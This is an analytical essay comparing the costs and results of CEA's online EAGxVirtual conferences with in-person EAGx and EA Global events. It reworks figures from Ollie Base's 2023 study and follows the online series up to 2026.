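Online attendees reported fewer connections in all of these comparisons, but their conferences cost far less to run. Ollie Base, who led the Community Events Programme at CEA, measured both connections and costs in a 2023 study, *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* He mainly compared EAGx conferences with retreats, which are much smaller, and discussed EAGxVirtual in an appendix.

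### The 2023 study

Base surveyed about 500 people in February and March 2023, three to eight months after they had attended an event. Around 90 per cent of the responses came from EAGx attendees. Respondents reported how many new connections they had made and how many of these were "impactful", meaning people who had sped up their path to impact or might do so, for instance by leading them to a job or a collaborator. They also described in their own words what they had gained.

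Base scored these descriptions in "impact points". Starting a project in one of the movement's cause areas earned 50 points, and getting a job, internship or full-time grant at one of its organisations earned 20. Shifting focus to one of those cause areas earned 10, and meeting a future collaborator earned 5. Meeting someone who inspired the attendee to take an opportunity or cause more seriously earned 1. Many answers, including "I met a like-minded EA", earned nothing. Base lowered a score if the attendee thought the outcome might have happened without the event.

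| Average per attendee, late 2022 | EAGxVirtual | In-person EAGx |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $50–80 | about $880 |
| New connections | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Impactful connections | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Impact points | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Cost per new connection | $18 | $113 |
| Cost per impactful connection | $43 | $267 |
| Cost per impact point | $163 | $800 |

The last three rows divide cost by result, using $65 for EAGxVirtual, the middle of its range. Online attendees got a little under half as much as in-person attendees, at less than a tenth of the cost. Base called EAGxVirtual by far the most cost-effective event of that half-year. He did not plan to switch entirely to virtual events, but became more in favour of them.

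The figure of $880 per attendee is probably too low. Base divided $3.14 million by 3,568 attendees at five EAGx conferences, which a footnote lists as in-person events in Australia, Singapore, Berlin, Rotterdam and Berkeley. But Base's averages for the group almost certainly include EAGxVirtual too. Base gives the group's average as 7.1 new connections, below the in-person average of 7.8. Averaging five conferences at 7.8 with EAGxVirtual at 3.7 gives 7.1, and the same calculation for impactful connections gives 3.0, which also matches Base's figure.

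The headcount probably includes online attendees too. EA Berlin's *Effective Altruism Berlin* says 900 people attended the Berlin conference. The event page *EAGxRotterdam 2022* gives up to 500 for Rotterdam, and about 600 people registered for Berkeley. If everyone in the headcount attended in person, that would leave more than 1,500 people for Singapore and Australia. If 900 attended online, it would leave a more believable 670. Taking out 900 online attendees at $80 each raises the in-person cost to about $1,150 per head, and the cost per new connection from $113 to about $147.

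The online cost is uncertain as well. It was $50 per person registered, or $80 per person who was online for at least a few hours. People who answered a survey months later were probably in the second group, so $80 is the better figure to use with their answers. At that cost, a new connection online comes to $22, still about a fifth of the in-person figure in the table, and an impact point comes to $200, about a quarter of the in-person figure.

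### How much the scores can bear

Base trusted the number of new connections most, because attendees gave roughly the same number when asked again months later. This is some evidence that people remember the connections they report straight after a conference, but it does not show that anyone asked a new connection for a favour.

Impact points come closer to what CEA cares about, but a few people determine much of the result. The top three stories from each event accounted for 20 to 55 per cent of its points. If the EAGx responses were spread evenly over six conferences, each had about 75 responses, and one more respondent who got a job because of EAGxVirtual could have raised its average from 0.4 to almost 0.7.

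When a reader on the EA Forum asked how much the ranking depended on the largest scores, Base lowered all 18 scores above 5 to 5. This raised the cost per impact point at EAGx conferences from $1,219 to $1,639 but left the figure for retreats at about $1,700, so most of the conferences' lead disappeared. These figures are higher than the $800 in the table partly because Base assumed that 16 per cent of the value of EAGx conferences would have arisen without CEA's support. Base did not report the same test for online against in-person conferences. If most of the 18 high scorers had attended in person, the test would have made EAGxVirtual look even better by comparison.

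Another reader disputed the scale, and would rather see fifty people take a cause more seriously than one person start a project. Base replied that a project meant something like full-time work for at least two people for several months, and that few outcomes had earned that score. A third reader worried that attendees are poor judges of what matters, since someone who becomes much more committed to doing good may report only that they had a nice time. Base agreed that this was a key limitation, and had often wished respondents had said more about a change they mentioned in passing.

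A case-control survey of EAGx attendees, posted on the EA Forum in 2024, found no changes in behaviour or attitudes after six months. This makes large benefits for the typical attendee seem unlikely, whether the conference is online or in person, though a survey of this kind could easily miss a few people whose careers changed.

### The cost of attendees' time

CEA's budget does not include what attendees give up to attend, such as their time. One reader guessed that a virtual weekend takes about half as much of an attendee's time as an in-person one. If it also produces half as many connections, the two formats produce about the same number of connections per hour of attendees' time. Base answered that organising costs fall by far more than half online, and the reader acknowledged leaving those costs out.

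If an attendee's time is worth the same amount, T, at either kind of event, then a connection costs (65 + T) ÷ 3.7 dollars online and (880 + T) ÷ 7.8 dollars in person, counting both money and time. The two costs are equal when T is about $670. For impact points, they are equal when T is about $400. Above those values, the in-person conference costs less per result. Spread over 20 hours, the two values come to $34 and $20 an hour, which is less than many professionals in rich countries earn.

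This is only an illustration, and the result depends mostly on the assumption of equal hours. If an online attendee spends half as much time, the in-person attendee's time would have to be worth about $13,700 before the online conference lost its lead on connections, and about $1,900 before it lost its lead on impact points. The calculation also leaves out travel days and the fares and hotels people pay for themselves, all of which would favour the online conference if counted. It leaves out the time of speakers, volunteers and mentors in both formats. It also assumes that the same person would get the average result at either event, which the surveys cannot show.

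For someone who could attend either, the cost of the extra results is the more useful figure. Going in person adds 4.1 connections and 0.7 impact points for another $815 of CEA's money, or about $200 per extra connection and $1,160 per extra point. The extra results may well be worth that much. For someone who cannot travel, the alternative to an online conference that yields 3.7 connections for $65 may be no conference at all.

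### In-person conferences have become cheaper

Base's figures date from a time of high spending. EA Global cost about $2,000 per attendee in 2023 and $1,600 in 2024, or $1,300 after subtracting what attendees paid. CEA cut weekend dinners, ran fewer talks at one conference and found cheaper venues. It reduced venue and catering spending for the London conference from $1.7 million to $800,000, with only slightly fewer attendees. In 2025 the net cost in London was around $850 per attendee, according to *A reflection on EA Global London*.

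EA Global attendees reported about 27,000 new connections in 2024, or 9.4 each, so a connection cost about $170 before ticket income. EAGx conferences were much cheaper, at a net $580 per attendee for about nine connections, or $64 per connection. One reason is that a conference for a few hundred people can use a university building. Few venues can hold EA Global, and those usually require organisers to buy the venue's expensive catering.

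Some recent EAGx conferences have cost less than that. Herbert reports that the 2025 Amsterdam conference cost €387 per attendee, down from €586 at the Dutch conference the year before. Attendees in Amsterdam made ten new connections each, at a cost of €39 per connection. The organisers' *EAGxAustralasia 2025 retrospective* gives costs of $382 to $452 per attendee, excluding travel support.

EAGxVirtual's 2022 cost of $18 per connection is still lower than any of these, but the gap has narrowed. With the 2024 figures for in-person EAGx conferences, and again assuming equal hours, the two formats cost the same per connection when time is valued at about $295, down from $670. The comparison uses figures from different years, and the later in-person costs may not include all the staff and organiser time that Base counted.

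The cost per online attendee may have fallen too. Base saw no real limit on attendance, so most of the cost need not grow with it. At $80 each, the 900 attendees in 2022 cost about $72,000. Spread over the 2,630 people who attended CEA's virtual events in 2025, the same sum would be $27 each. But CEA does not seem to have published the cost of EA Connect, which its own staff organised and its marketing team helped to promote, so the actual cost per person could be higher or lower than in 2022.

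### Why not hold only online conferences?

A CEA staff member conceded on the EA Forum that CEA might run only virtual conferences if it cared only about connections per dollar, but thought that would be a mistake. In theory, CEA was aiming for changes of plan per dollar, weighted by how much good each change would do, but it had no measure of this. Base's impact points are probably the closest thing to one. The online conference also produced about five times as many impact points per dollar, a smaller lead than its more than sixfold lead in connections.

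A stronger reason is that a very low cost can make almost any result look good. The director of an organisation in the movement told Base that it had once held an online conference for 75 people for $200. No in-person event could match that price of less than $3 per person, yet the director knew hardly anyone who thought the online format was any good. The director would have skipped every conference to attend one particular summit of people working on effective giving, which they valued about ten times as highly as whatever else they would have done with the time. Base replied that such experienced people are not the main audience for community-building events.

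CEA also cannot simply move its money from in-person conferences to online ones. At $65 each, a million dollars would pay for more than 15,000 additional online attendees, several times as many as have ever come. An online conference can grow only if more people want to attend and, for their meetings to be useful, if more experienced people give up their time. Its low cost is therefore a good reason to hold one each year alongside the in-person conferences, but does little to justify replacing them.

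In *CEA Community Events Retrospective*, Base wrote that learning was probably worth more to attendees than connections, but that they could probably find it elsewhere, for example in online resources. This is a particular problem for a conference that streams its talks, because someone who would otherwise have read the same arguments on a website has gained less than their survey answer suggests.

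### Access and climate

One reader thought Base should have put EAGxVirtual at the top of the study, as possibly its most important finding. Besides the cost, the reader pointed out that virtual events suit parents and people with several jobs, offer something to people rejected from other conferences, and make the movement less dependent on a few cities. Base agreed, and said an earlier draft had made the result more prominent.

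CEA (2025) made a similar case two weeks before EA Connect, calling virtual events one of its most cost-effective ways of connecting people who cannot easily attend in person. The strength of this case depends on how many such people attend the virtual events, which the published figures do not include.

Some things may also work better online. The person who set up the career fair's Gather Town space told Base that people waiting to speak to an organisation could easily listen to the conversation in front of them, so one answer could serve three or more people, which is difficult in a noisy hall. The commenter, who admitted to being very biased, thought organisers could do more with the online format if they stopped imitating a physical conference.

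Supporters also cite the climate. A speaker at the 2022 conference listed lower emissions from flights among its advantages, and the agriculture, nutrition and health conference that moved online in 2020 and 2021 cut its emissions by 425 tons. But that conference replaced in-person meetings, whereas EAGxVirtual from 2022 onwards took place in addition to them. Its climate benefit would be small unless CEA held fewer in-person conferences or people chose the online one instead. The access argument is about people who would otherwise have stayed at home, so the two benefits mostly come from different attendees.

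### Summits and regional conferences as an alternative

CEA can also reach newcomers by holding more events near them. The EA Forum's *EA Summits* (2025) describes Summits as cheap events that local groups can adapt to their own community with little oversight, and says CEA hopes they will extend its reach, especially in low- and middle-income countries. A local group can hold its Summit in the local language, which is hard for an international online conference. Attendees who get on well can also meet again the following week.

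The number of Summits grew from three in 2024 to nine in 2025, and total attendance grew from 409 to 1,095. *CEA is growing again* reports that the cost per attendance stayed the same but does not give the amount, so it is unclear how Summits compare with an online conference on cost. Summits are smaller, at about 120 people each, and CEA would need 22 of them to match its online attendance in 2025.

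EAGx conferences have also spread. CEA supported its first ones in Nigeria and São Paulo in 2025. In 2026, organisers planned others in Mexico City, Singapore and India, along with Summits in cities including Jakarta, Lusaka and Buenos Aires. According to *EAGx and Summit events are coming up*, EAGx conferences are for people already engaged with effective altruism or doing related professional work, so Summits suit newcomers better.

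Someone in Lusaka who wants an introduction to effective altruism may now be better off at the Summit there than online. But an animal welfare researcher who wants to meet others in the same field may find none at a local event. In-person events also do little for people who cannot leave home for a day, or who live far from any group able to organise one. New regional events therefore weaken the argument that online conferences are needed for access, but do not remove it.

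### The position in 2026

CEA's growth model counts attending an online event or a Summit as exploring effective altruism. It places EA Global a stage above EAGx, as a sign of commitment to having an impact. CEA warns that the model will often be wrong about individuals. For example, attending EA Connect would count the same for an experienced attendee who hired someone there as for a newcomer who watched one talk.

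On these numbers, online conferences play a small part in CEA's growth. CEA counted about 58,000 people as at least exploring effective altruism in 2025, so the 2,630 virtual attendees were at most 4.5 per cent of them. Zach and Oscar (2026), CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, wrote that their ambitious targets from 2027 would focus on people in the later stages, because growth there better reflects impact that has already happened. That could count against an online conference. But they also wanted every stage to grow by at least 10 to 15 per cent in 2026, and the exploring group would find it harder to grow that much if it lost more than 2,000 attendees.

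In December 2024, CEA planned to give the online conference a higher standing the following year as an "EA Global: Virtual", with no date yet, but it eventually held EA Connect instead. Shortly before that conference, CEA said it was considering separate events for newcomers and experienced people in 2026. It had kept the two groups together in 2025 because they could share the talks and mix at meetups, and because newcomers could see experienced people in action. It described the joint event as a test of whether those benefits outweighed the extra complexity.

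The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) does not seem to have published the result of that test or announced an online conference for 2026. In June 2026, EA Connect's website still advertised the December 2025 event. By August, CEA's calendar no longer had an EA Connect heading, and in late October it listed nine upcoming conferences, running to May 2027, all of them in person. CEA had announced the December 2025 conference that August, so a 2026 edition on the same schedule would have appeared by late October. The calendar does not show whether CEA has ended the series, postponed it or not yet decided.
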